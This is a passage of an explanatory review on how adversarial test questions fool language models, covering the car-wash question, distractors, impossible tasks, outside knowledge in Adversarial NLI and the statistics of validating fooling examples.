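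People who repeated the question got mixed results from the start. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), a report published on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday on 13 February, describes an internet personality who asked ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT recommended walking, but Gemini recommended driving and asked whether he planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Some readers reported that ChatGPT had given them the right answer.

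Wunderlich published a larger test the same month, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that sells access to language models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 models chose driving on the first run. Over ten further runs, five models chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models never did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

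Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the same question through the company Rapidata, and 71.5 percent chose driving. By his own scores, 46 of the 53 models did worse, though he gives the number as 48. The human figure is surprisingly low, perhaps because people chose quickly between two buttons. If three people from this group validated the question by majority vote, it would fail about one time in five.

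A model can give the correct answer without identifying the problem. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving, but it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the extra food pollutes more than the short drive. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking.

### More time to reason

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. With thinking on, a model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. Hay expects a model to do better the more reasoning it can produce.

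Christopher Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* provides some support for this. He asked consumer chatbots a slightly different version of the question, with a car wash 100 feet away, and scored one response for each setting. In May 2026, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, giving an identical answer that recommended walking. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so GPT-5.2's score of 0 out of 10 in his test does not show that it would also fail when given more time.

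Size and thinking don't explain all the results. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three modes, including the one with thinking, while a smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed with thinking on and off. Newer models were not always better. Mistral 3 answered correctly in two of three modes in March, but its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, failed in every mode in May. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

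Horrocks also describes a failure like those produced by a related tactic, changing a well-known puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant who has picked one of three doors should switch after the host opens a losing one. But if the doors are transparent and she can see the prize behind her own door, she should stay. A model that recognises the puzzle may still recommend switching, because it responds to the puzzle as a whole rather than to a single word.

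In April, DeepSeek R1 seems to have treated the car-wash question as a familiar riddle. Its written reasoning first arrived at "drive", then identified the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". In May, the reasoning again mentioned a riddle, but the answer was "drive". Horrocks says DeepSeek had updated the model in between, which may explain the improvement. But a model that was right half the time would also fail the first time and succeed the second in a quarter of such comparisons.

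### Testing whether the distance is to blame

These tests show that models fail the question but not that the distance causes the failure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated this with seven models that let researchers read the exact probability of each answer. They calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so that a positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2, for instance, means that the model gives "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive". Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six versions of a question about a car wash 100 metres away, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8.

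The researchers then hid or replaced either the distance or the stated goal of washing the car. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. So the models focused on the wrong words, in the sense that the distance influenced their answers more than the goal did. The size of the difference depended heavily on what replaced the original words, and Li and colleagues don't rely on the exact figures.

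For a more precise test, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the scores with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near. If a model had fully taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, its score would favour driving at every distance. Instead, the scores at distance d followed approximately

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

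where δ is a fixed negative number for each model, between −2.0 and −10.1. Mentioning the car wash made driving more likely, but the distance still affected the answer much as it did for coffee. The six models that failed at 100 metres switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The remaining model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its score also depended on the distance. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with (0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away), so an average shift of −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving. In Wunderlich's test, the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs, so its success in Li and colleagues' test seems to depend on the wording or the answer format.

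### Removing the hidden requirement

A model may also answer "drive" because it tends to choose the more cautious option. To test for this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In one pair, they replaced "couch" with "lamp", which is much easier to carry. For the car wash, they suggest making the trip about buying a gift card, so that the car can stay at home.

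They tested the versions of ten models available in July 2026. The table shows how often five of them, and the people who checked the scenarios, chose the option that meets the requirement, such as driving. The difference is calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 82.6 |
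| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 |

The human figures are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which their raters mostly agreed. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement. Claude chose the cautious option too often when there was no requirement, but that is usually a less serious mistake. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to a car wash can't wash the car. The difference in the last column weights both mistakes equally.

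Most of the ten models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the original question. Together they met this requirement 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for each other kind of hidden requirement. GPT-5.4 met it 47 percent of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average. The distractor still worked on many models that handled other hidden requirements well.

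Li and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant clause on its own, such as one about the couch's light gray cover, changed results by at most 2.3 percentage points. The large drops on GSM-NoOp don't necessarily contradict this, because the models, tasks and distractors were different. A distractor probably has to point to a wrong answer to have much effect. The colour of a couch doesn't favour either option, but a model may wrongly subtract a count of burnt loaves.

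Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. In a separate test of 14 models, Li and colleagues wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue for 19 scenarios. Average accuracy was 70.0 percent with the strong cue, 76.1 percent with the medium one and 84.3 percent with the weak one.

### Several numbers and an impossible task

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used numbers to distract models from the fact that a task is impossible. Their 1,145 questions include attempts to carry water in a slotted spoon and to light a lighter 50 metres underwater. A model passed if it identified the problem and refused to give a plan or a calculation.

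Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 14.4 percent. Average scores fell as questions included more irrelevant figures, which agrees with the results on word problems.

These scores are much worse than those from Li and colleagues, partly because Wu and colleagues had language models generate and rewrite the questions, then kept the ones that fooled a strong model. They acknowledge that the test exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use. Their main results also include no human score, so it isn't clear how many people would overlook the same problems.

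Some models noticed that the task was impossible but helped anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86.2 percent of the cases where it recognised the problem, but they exclude cases where it refused. Including refusals lowers the figure to about 56 percent for GLM-5.1, and from 53.1 to about 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.1 still helped in more than half of the cases where it recognised the problem, so failing to notice the problem was only part of its difficulty.

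The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had recognised the problem and complied, and asked those models about the relevant fact directly, without the surrounding task and numbers. The models gave a sound answer more than 90 percent of the time, so most of these errors did not come from missing knowledge.

### Whether a better prompt removes the error

If the model already has the knowledge it needs, instructions might help it resist the distractor. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs for each. The model never recommended driving when it received only the car-wash question. It recommended driving in 30 percent of runs when it also received details about the user's car and where it was parked, and in 85 percent when it was instead told to work through the situation, task, action and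 result before answering.

The benefit can disappear inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up check in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 runs when given the same four-part instruction alone. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

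Wu and colleagues also raised two models' scores by telling them to check first whether a task was possible. But every question in their test described an impossible task, and driving was always the right answer in the car-wash experiments. An instruction that just makes a model more suspicious, or more inclined to drive, would improve these scores without helping the model tell when the requirement applies.

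Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to check for this. They tried three general instructions on four models and found a reliable improvement in only one of the twelve combinations, a gain of 4.1 points for DeepSeek R1. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering barely changed its accuracy when the requirement applied, but made it act on the requirement 4.9 points more often when the requirement had been removed.

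## Relying on real-world knowledge the model lacks or fails to apply

Readers use facts that a text leaves out. When a news story reports that a motorcyclist hit a lamppost, they assume that the lamppost was standing still. A writer who relies on such a fact can fool a model without using any misleading words. In 2020, Meta AI described this tactic as using knowledge the model has no access to, which covers only some of the errors. A model can also fail to use a fact it has learned, or use one where the text leaves the question open.

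### Four kinds of error

A model may never have learned the fact that an example depends on. Nie and colleagues illustrate outside knowledge with the sentence "You can't reach the sea directly from Rwanda", but give no passage to go with it. A writer could use this fact by describing a lorry that leaves Kigali, the Rwandan capital, with coffee for an ocean-going ship, and adding the hypothesis that the driver will have to cross a border to reach the port. The hypothesis is true because Rwanda has no coast, but a model that has not learned this has no reason to choose "true" over "undetermined".

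An example may also depend on a fact newer than the model's training data. The claim that *Toolbox Murders* was "both 41 years old and 15 years old" depends on the year being 2019, and the model labelled it false. A model can't learn from its training data how much time has passed since training ended.

Sometimes a model fails to apply a fact it has probably learned. After the story about the motorcyclist, a writer offered the hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary" and explained that lampposts don't typically move, but the model labelled it undetermined. RoBERTa's training text very likely contained relevant information about lampposts, but nobody tested the model on that fact separately. Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks provide better evidence, because models usually answered correctly when asked directly about the fact that made a task impossible.

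A model can also use outside knowledge to answer a question the text leaves open. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) told models to label a person's occupation only if the text stated or clearly implied it. For "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", GPT-5.6 Luna chose entertainment. The famous Sheryl Crow is a singer, but the sentence gives no occupation and could be about another person with the same name.

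A wrong label alone doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. In the lorry example, a researcher could ask the model separately whether Rwanda has a coast. If it answers correctly, it had the fact and failed to use it, and if it doesn't, the example was testing geography. The writers for Adversarial NLI couldn't ask such questions freely, because the target models could only choose between three labels.

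### The Facts, Containment and Plausibility tags

Williams and colleagues tagged the Adversarial NLI examples using a scheme in which Facts is one of three main subtypes of reasoning. The Facts tag covers common facts that an average person would know but a model might not, such as the current year or the country where koalas and kangaroos live. It also covers obviously false statements, such as the claim that there is only one job in Ireland.

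Some of these facts are closer to safe assumptions. One context describes HMAS Lonsdale, a former naval training base in Port Melbourne that originally had a different name. A writer claimed it was in Perth before the name change, and explained that a naval base cannot be moved. The model labelled the claim undetermined, but both validators agreed it was false. Navies do sometimes relocate bases, but a reader told only that the base changed its name will assume it stayed in the same place.

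Other examples with the Facts tag depend on knowing how people behave. In one news story, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The hypothesis is true, since people don't normally chant a name they think is wrong, but the model labelled it undetermined.

The containment tag covers places inside other places, dates inside longer periods, and parts of things. In one example, a film came out on 5 October 1935, and the hypothesis was that it came out in the same month as Halloween. The tag also applies when a reader has to work out that a car with a flat has a damaged tyre.

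For plausibility, the expert marks a claim as likely, unlikely or debatable, based on their impression of how likely it is to be true. Likely claims include that new computer games often have bugs and that lead actors get paid the most. An unlikely claim is that the orangutans in a documentary were learning to fly by building their own planes. Debatable claims often contain opinions.

The table shows the share of all examples in each round with each tag. An example can have more than one.

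| Tag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 19.6% | 25.6% | 26.5% |
| Containment | 11.0% | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| Plausibility, likely | 25.7% | 23.9% | 22.7% |
| Plausibility, unlikely | 6.2% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Plausibility, debatable | 3.1% | 6.5% | 10.8% |

Williams and colleagues suggest that debatable claims became more common because the third round used new kinds of text. The increase in the Facts tag is harder to interpret because the two experts agreed about it only 64.3 percent of the time (kappa 0.26). They agreed much better on the containment of places (kappa 0.56). It is easier to notice that a reader must know which country a city is in than to list every ordinary fact that a sentence depends on.

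Examples tagged Facts were not much harder than other reasoning examples for the model that writers tried to fool in the third round. On the second round's examples, that model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.40 for Facts, 0.43 for likely claims and 0.38 for containment.

### Plausible claims that the text does not settle

Some reasoning examples depend less on knowledge than on not inferring more than the text supports. One context describes an Indian politician, Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, as the elder brother of a novelist. The writer claimed that Karanth had a brother who was both a novelist and a politician. This may be true, but the text only establishes that the brother was a novelist, so the correct label is undetermined, whereas the model labelled the claim true.

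In another example, an official called Melton says that if there isn't enough money for payroll on 19 October, there will be by 26 October. The writer claimed that payroll would be late and come on the 26th. The model labelled this true as well, apparently treating a possibility as a fact.

In the first round, 58.4 percent of examples had a reasoning tag, and 31.3 percent both had that tag and were undetermined. Not all of these undetermined reasoning examples made a plausible claim that the text didn't settle, because only 25.7 percent of the round's examples contained a claim that the expert considered likely. Even if every example with a likely claim was an undetermined reasoning example, they would make up at most 82 percent of the undetermined reasoning examples, or 44 percent of all reasoning examples.

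The published shares don't set a minimum, because Williams and colleagues don't divide the finer tags by label. Another 32.7 percent of the first round's examples had a reasoning tag but not the "likely" tag, which is enough to account for all the undetermined ones.

The scores of two models give indirect evidence on whether missing knowledge explains the errors. Over all three rounds, ALBERT gave the correct label an average probability of 0.62 on likely claims, 0.54 on unlikely ones and 0.43 on debatable ones, but only 0.21 on Facts examples and 0.22 on containment. A small version of BERT shows almost the same pattern. Guessing would give 0.33, so a simple lack of knowledge doesn't explain why a model did much better than that on some tags and worse on others. A model that favoured the label "undetermined" would produce these scores if most of the likely, unlikely and debatable claims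 were undetermined and most of the Facts and containment examples were true or false.

The examples that Williams and colleagues print fit this explanation. Of the eight with a plausibility tag, six are undetermined, while those with the Facts tag are all true or false. Although they chose these examples to illustrate the scheme rather than at random, more than half of the likely claims were probably undetermined. If so, this tactic accounts for more than one in eight of the first round's verified fooling examples.

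In the printed examples, the model usually chose the label that matched how likely the claim was. It labelled every likely claim true. For an unlikely claim about money that "got up and walked away", it chose false, although the correct label was undetermined. A writer can therefore exploit the model's knowledge by finding a claim that is likely in the real world but fits the text only loosely.

People make the same mistake. One of the three validators accepted the claim about Karanth's brother as true, and another thought the claim about payroll was false, but the majority agreed with the writer in both cases.

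### When the right answer depends on the date

The label for *Toolbox Murders* was correct in 2019, but by the end of 2026 the films will be 48 and 22 years old. A current model that correctly labels the statement false is wrong according to the dataset.

Williams and colleagues give a case whose label was already unclear when they tagged it. The context describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film, and the hypothesis is "Henry V is 7 years old this year". If y is the current year, the film's age is

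y − 2012 if the anniversary of its first broadcast has passed, and y − 2013 if it has not.

The film therefore turned seven sometime in 2019. If the hypothesis means that the film has its seventh anniversary this year, it was true throughout 2019. If it means that the film is already seven, whether it was true that year depends on the month of the broadcast and the month when the writer wrote the sentence. In 2026 it is false on either reading. Williams and colleagues consider false and undetermined the possible labels, depending on these dates.

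The problem is less obvious in a statement about the western *Diablo*. The context says it was Scott Eastwood's first western as the star, and the writer claimed that it was his last. The label is "false", but a first western can also be the last. The answer depends on whether he made another afterwards, and he might still do so. The expert marked the example as ambiguous.

Some examples that involve the current date stay valid as time passes. Another context describes the Argentine footballer Raúl Osella, who was born in 1984 and played for the national under-17 team in 2001. The hypothesis is that he no longer plays for that team. A reader needs to know roughly what year it is and what "under-17" means, but the hypothesis, once true, stays true. The model labelled it undetermined.

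A writer could avoid the problem by putting the year in the statement, for example "the two films were 41 and 15 years old in 2019." The label would then stay correct, but the example would test subtraction instead of knowledge of the current year. Researchers who want to test that knowledge could record the date of writing and give that date to any model they test later.

### Facts that the validators don't know

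A writer needs a fact that the model lacks or overlooks and that most validators have. In Adversarial NLI, an example was accepted if two validators supported the writer's label, with a third deciding if the first two disagreed. Suppose that each validator knows the fact with probability p, and that those who don't know it choose another label without looking it up. The probability that the example passes is

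p² + 2p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

An example passes if the first two validators both know the fact, or if only one of them does and the third does too. If 90 percent of people know the fact, about 97 percent of such examples pass, compared with 78 percent if 70 percent know it and 22 percent if 30 percent do. Writers who use obscure facts will therefore lose most of their examples that fool the model, even if the labels are correct.

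As models learn more, the facts they still lack tend to be ones that few people know. Humanity's Last Exam dealt with this problem by using specialists as both writers and reviewers.

Validators can also disagree about whether to use a fact they know. One context gives instructions for the limbo, and the hypothesis is that limbo is a type of dance. The confirmed label is undetermined, presumably because the passage never calls it a dance. Williams and colleagues' expert considered this an error. But anyone who labels the limbo example undetermined because the text doesn't settle it should label the Rwandan lorry example the same way. The instructions asked what was definitely correct "given the context", which allows both views. A model that applies either view consistently can't match the labels in both cases.

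### Passages that contradict common knowledge

Writers can also reverse the tactic by using a passage that contradicts common knowledge, so that relying on that knowledge leads to the wrong answer. *Locke's Holiday* (Søgaard, 2021) tested this on programs that copy their answers from a passage. When given "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." and asked what Washington was, the programs consistently answered "a city". Søgaard compares this to belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

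Søgaard wrote 20 short passages of this kind and had three crowdworkers answer the question about each. All 60 answers were correct. He then used the passages as templates for a larger test, AUTO-LOCKE. A program replaced the word the question asked about and its answer with random words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. It filled the other two places with words that tend to appear in texts similar to those containing the word asked about. One result was "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn." When asked what ranch was, the system NAQANet answered "vineyard" instead of "lobe".

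The table compares four systems on the 11,699 AUTO-LOCKE examples and on SQuAD 2.0, a standard test based on Wikipedia. An exact match is identical to the reference answer, while the overlap score also gives credit for shared words.

| System | AUTO-LOCKE, exact match | AUTO-LOCKE, overlap | SQuAD 2.0, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 15.9% | 27.6% | 59.2% |
| ELMo-BiDAF | 30.4% | 34.6% | 59.3% |
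| TransformerQA | 26.7% | 39.0% | 86.5% |
| NAQANet | 9.6% | 17.4% | 80.9% |

All four did much worse on AUTO-LOCKE, although its passages are only two clauses long. Søgaard calls ELMo-BiDAF by far the best and suggests that systems with stronger language models may be more prone to belief bias. The figures only weakly support this. TransformerQA, which is based on RoBERTa, has a higher overlap score than ELMo-BiDAF, and its exact-match score is less than four points lower. NAQANet did worst, but it had trained on the number questions in DROP, while the others had trained on SQuAD 2.0.

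It isn't clear how many of the errors come from a clash with common beliefs. The similar words in the generated passages could also act as distractors, so Søgaard tested 500 examples of the Washington type with random words in their place. NAQANet's exact-match score rose from 15 to 21 percent. He concludes that distractors explain little of the failure and that the clash with common beliefs is the main cause.

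However, one of the remaining errors doesn't look like belief bias. Given "Bondsman is a winning post. Megillah is a giantism", NAQANet answered that a bondsman was "Megillah", which no common belief supports. The rare words and strange, short passages may have confused the system whether or not the statements were true. Filling the same templates with true statements would have helped separate these explanations, but Søgaard does not report such a comparison. He also tested people only on the 20 passages he wrote himself, so the perfect human score doesn't apply directly to the generated ones.

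### When the text is silent about a famous person

Wang and Song tested current models with short texts they wrote about ordinary people who share a name with someone famous. They chose the 995 famous people from among the most-read biographies on English Wikipedia in the year to October 2026. Some texts contradicted the famous person's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no age, occupation or country and mentioned only a detail such as joining a choir.

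The researchers also used each text with up to four control names. One was an invented name that suited the same region and gender, and others shared the famous person's first name or surname. The models could always answer "cannot determine". If a model gave the famous person's occupation more often for the real name than for the invented one, that was evidence that it had used knowledge about that person.

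Wang and Song ran the test in late October 2026 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, collecting one answer per prompt. They first checked whether the models recognised the people, and each model recognised between 93 and 99 percent of them.

When the text contradicted the famous person's life, none of the three models gave the real fact from memory instead. All three labelled the stated occupation correctly at least 99.9 percent of the time. They also avoided this error when the text only hinted at the facts, for instance by describing the person's work. Claude's accuracy on occupation fell to 93.9 percent in that case, but its mistakes did not match the famous person's occupation.

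Wang and Song's results differ sharply from AUTO-LOCKE's, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Wang and Song's texts describe people who have famous names but ordinary lives. They contain nothing as odd as a city that is a number, and no second statement that offers a tempting answer. Their results show that a writer can no longer expect to fool these models just by giving a celebrity a different job.

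The results differed when the texts gave no relevant information. The table shows how much more often each model gave the famous person's details for the real name than for the invented one.

| Detail missing from the text | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0 points | 0 points | 17.0 points |
| Age group | 0 points | 0 points | 14.9 points |
| Country | 0 points | 0 points | 6.8 points |

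Luna never gave these details for the invented names, or for names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person. Of the 359 unsupported labels it gave for the real names, 354 were true of the famous person, so someone checking them against an encyclopedia would mark almost all of them correct. Wang and Song call Luna's behaviour a memory shortcut and point out that a human checker who recognises the name may make the same mistake.

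The effect was strongest for people who had attracted attention steadily over the year. The difference on occupation was 30.7 points for them, compared with 7.3 for people whose page views came mostly from a single month. Total page views made no reliable difference. People who have been famous for longer may appear more often in a model's training text, although Wang and Song did not test this.

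The instructions also affected the difference on occupation, which rose from 17.0 to 29.3 points when Wang and Song promised Luna a bonus for each specific answer, and to 25.7 points when they warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. The warning was meant to encourage care, but Luna seems to have taken accuracy to mean being right about the world.

Adding a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a name with a celebrity reduced the difference to zero, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. But on texts that indicated the person's gender, the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9 to 77.7 percent, partly because Luna declined to answer too often. The placeholder raised that accuracy to 100 percent, since it left the pronouns as the only clue.

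Whether Luna's answer about Sheryl Crow counts as an error depends on the task. Wang and Song's instructions clearly restrict the model to the text, but Adversarial NLI examples often require it to add facts of its own, as with Rwanda and the sea. A writer who wants to fool a model through its own knowledge therefore needs instructions that make clear whether outside facts count. Even with such instructions, Luna avoided the error about five times in six on occupation, and the other two models never made it on any of the three details.

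### Larger models and web search

In 2020, GPT-3 did little better than chance on Adversarial NLI, even though it had 175 billion parameters and was far larger than the models the dataset's writers had tried to fool. This result doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the facts, because the dataset tests grammar, arithmetic and wordplay as well as outside knowledge.

By 2026, asking about widely known facts about people was a poor way to fool a model. In Wang and Song's recognition test, the models gave the right age group for 97 to 99 percent of the famous people they recognised and the right occupation for 91 to 93 percent. They did worse on country, at 87 to 88 percent, partly because many of these people were born in one country and live in another. Some of those mistakes may come from different interpretations of the question.

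Rare facts probably still offer writers more scope to fool models. Although the prompt told the models not to guess, Gemini claimed to recognise 19.9 percent of the invented names, Luna 14.5 percent and Claude 5.1 percent. Wang and Song had screened out only the names of fairly prominent people, so a few may belong to real minor figures, but this is unlikely to explain Gemini's rate. A question about an obscure person could fool a model that treats unknown names as familiar, provided that the validators can establish the right answer.

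The same test included whether a person is still alive, which can change after training. The models were right about this for 95 to 97 percent of the people they recognised. Many people read a biography after its subject dies, so a sample based on the past year's page views may include unusually many recent deaths. Wang and Song don't say how many of the mistakes involved deaths after the models' training ended, and some may have other causes.

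The car-wash tests and Wu and colleagues' direct questions suggest that strong models usually have everyday physical knowledge but sometimes fail to apply it. There is less evidence on social knowledge. The example of the goose and its chanting crowd fooled a model from 2019, but these tests don't show how often a similar example would fool a current one.

None of these experiments measured the effect of web search, but the four kinds of error suggest what it would be. A model that can search would quickly find that Rwanda has no coast, and could find that someone died last week. To work out the ages of the two *Toolbox Murders* films, it would need only today's date. Tactics that depend on missing or recent facts should therefore be much less effective against such a model, unless the fact is hard to find online.

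Search is less likely to help with the lamppost, because a model is unlikely to look up a fact it hasn't identified as relevant. Search could even do harm with the sentence about Sheryl Crow's garden, because the results would mostly be about the singer and would make "entertainment" look better supported, even though the text would still give no evidence for it. A writer trying to fool a model with search would do better to hide the need for a fact than to look for an obscure one. The lorry leaving Kigali is a harder test than the question "Does Rwanda have a coast?", because the model first has to work out that the coast matters.

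## Checking that the model is wrong and the example is fair

When a model's answer differs from the writer's, the writer may be wrong. Suppose a context says that a museum opens at ten every day except Monday. A hurried writer might mistakenly label "The museum opens at ten on Tuesday" false. "The museum opens at ten on weekdays" is ambiguous, because it could mean some weekdays or all of them. A writer who labels "The museum is closed today" true because she is writing on a Monday has relied on a fact the reader doesn't have. A model could disagree with the writer in all three cases without making a mistake.

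Even examples that pass a check can be debatable. In a story from Adversarial NLI, Greg answers a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The writer's hypothesis was that he gave some of it, which she labeled "false". The model predicted "true", but both validators agreed with the writer. In everyday English "some" suggests "not all", but anyone who gives all of the information also gives some of it, so a logician would accept the model's answer.

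Another context says that Bernardo Provenzano, a member of the Sicilian Mafia, "was suspected" of having led one of its factions. The writer claimed that Provenzano's leadership was never confirmed, and both validators accepted this as true. The model labelled it undetermined, which is also defensible because the text doesn't rule out a later confirmation. Validators can show that other people read an example as the writer does, but the model's label may still be reasonable.

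### Two validators and a tie-break

Nie and colleagues accepted an example that appeared to fool the model if two validators agreed with the writer's label. A third validator broke ties. One writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, although the context contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones. Two validators agreed with the writer that this was false and one chose "undetermined", so the example passed.

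If two validators agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the researchers used the example only for training. The researchers discarded examples on which the validators reached no agreement.

The verified error rate can leave out real model errors. There are three possible labels, so validators may choose one that neither the writer nor the model chose. Both were then wrong, but the example doesn't count as a verified error.

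Majority voting is better at removing wrong labels than at removing ambiguous examples. The table shows how often an example passes under three rules if each validator has a given probability of agreeing with the writer, independently of the other validators.

| Chance that a validator agrees with the writer | Both of two | Two, with a third to break ties | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
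| 90% (clear and correct) | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| 50% (ambiguous) | 25% | 50% | 19% |
| 20% (wrong label) | 4% | 10% | 1% |

Under the tie-break rule, an example that divides people evenly passes half the time. Requiring four votes out of five, as DynaSent did for its test set, removes most ambiguous examples and keeps most clear ones, but it takes five validators instead of two or three. It also helps less if validators tend to make the same mistake.

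Nie and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two people, of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 for the three rounds. SNLI's was 0.70, so the validators may seem to have agreed as well as on an ordinary dataset. But these figures cover only the development and test sets, which contain only examples that passed. On each of those, at least one of the first two validators had agreed with the writer. Let x be the share that needed a third validator. Comparing the writer and the first two validators in pairs gives an average agreement of 1 − 2x/3. Chance agreement is about 1/3 because the labels are balanced, so

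κ = (1 − 2x/3 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1 − x

The published kappas therefore imply that 28, 31 and 32 percent of the retained examples needed a third validator. They don't measure agreement on the examples that failed.

### Why validators confirmed fewer errors in later rounds

The table compares the share of submissions on which the model and the writer disagreed, before any checking, with the verified error rate. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

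| Round | Before checking | After checking | Share of apparent errors confirmed | Unconfirmed per 100 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% | 11.4 |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% | 8.9 |
| 3, Wikipedia part | 14.79% | 6.92% | 47% | 7.9 |

The new kinds of text in the third round can't explain the drop, because the share had already fallen in the second round, which used only Wikipedia. The Wikipedia part of the third round has the lowest share of all.

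A better model would produce much of this drop even if the writers and validators stayed the same. Let e be the share of submissions that are faulty, and assume that the model disagrees with the writer on all of them. Let h be the share of sound submissions that fool the model. The faulty share of apparent errors is then

e ÷ (e + (1 − e)h)

If e is 10 percent, faulty examples make up 36 percent of apparent errors when h is 20 percent, and 55 percent when h is 9 percent. The share rises because real errors become rarer as the model improves, while the writers' mistakes do not. The published rates roughly fit this pattern. Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell by 56 percent and unconfirmed ones by 25 percent.

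Writers may also have turned to vaguer statements when clear ones stopped working, especially since ambiguous examples can pay well even if validators reject most of them. Williams and colleagues' expert found more examples with several reasonable labels in the third round than in the first, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, validators may have wrongly rejected more fair examples as the examples became harder.

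Experts could separate these explanations by relabelling a random sample of rejected examples from each round without seeing the earlier labels. If most of the rejected examples were plain mistakes in every round, the model's improvement would be enough to explain the drop. More examples with two defensible labels would suggest that the writers had changed tactics, and more cases in which the expert agreed with the writer would suggest that the validators were responsible. Researchers would also need to check some examples that the model labelled correctly to find out how often writers make mistakes in general. Nie and colleagues did not check these examples.

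The validators' own mistakes affect the verified rate too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for measuring a model's accuracy with fallible human checkers, and the same formula works for apparent errors. Let θ be the share of apparent errors that are fair examples, s the chance that validators accept a fair one, and α the chance that they accept an unfair one. They will accept a share

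r = sθ + α(1 − θ), which gives θ = (r − α) ÷ (s − α)

Suppose s is 0.97 and α is 0.10, as for the clear and wrongly labelled examples under the tie-break rule. Then about 60 percent of apparent errors would have been fair in the first round and 44 percent in the second. Unfair examples would have made up 7 percent of those the validators accepted in the first round and 11 percent in the second, even though the validators were equally careful in both. These values of s and α are assumptions, but researchers can measure the real ones by giving validators examples whose status is known.

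### The 33 percent figure for inference

Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 33.24 percent for inference on Dynabench, while Nie and colleagues report 9.52 percent for the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. Both rates are validated errors divided by all examples, and the Dynabench figure supposedly covers the same three rounds plus the start of a fourth.

The fourth round is too small to account for the difference. Dynabench lists 170,294 examples, and the first three rounds contain 169,265 of them, which leaves 1,029 for the fourth. Even if all 1,029 had fooled the models, the combined rate would be only about 10 percent.

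Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The 33.24 percent may refer only to the new examples, since 342 errors out of 1,029 would give that figure. This is weak evidence, because about one in ten percentages with two decimal places would match some whole number of errors out of 1,029. In any case, the two figures don't show that the error rate tripled.

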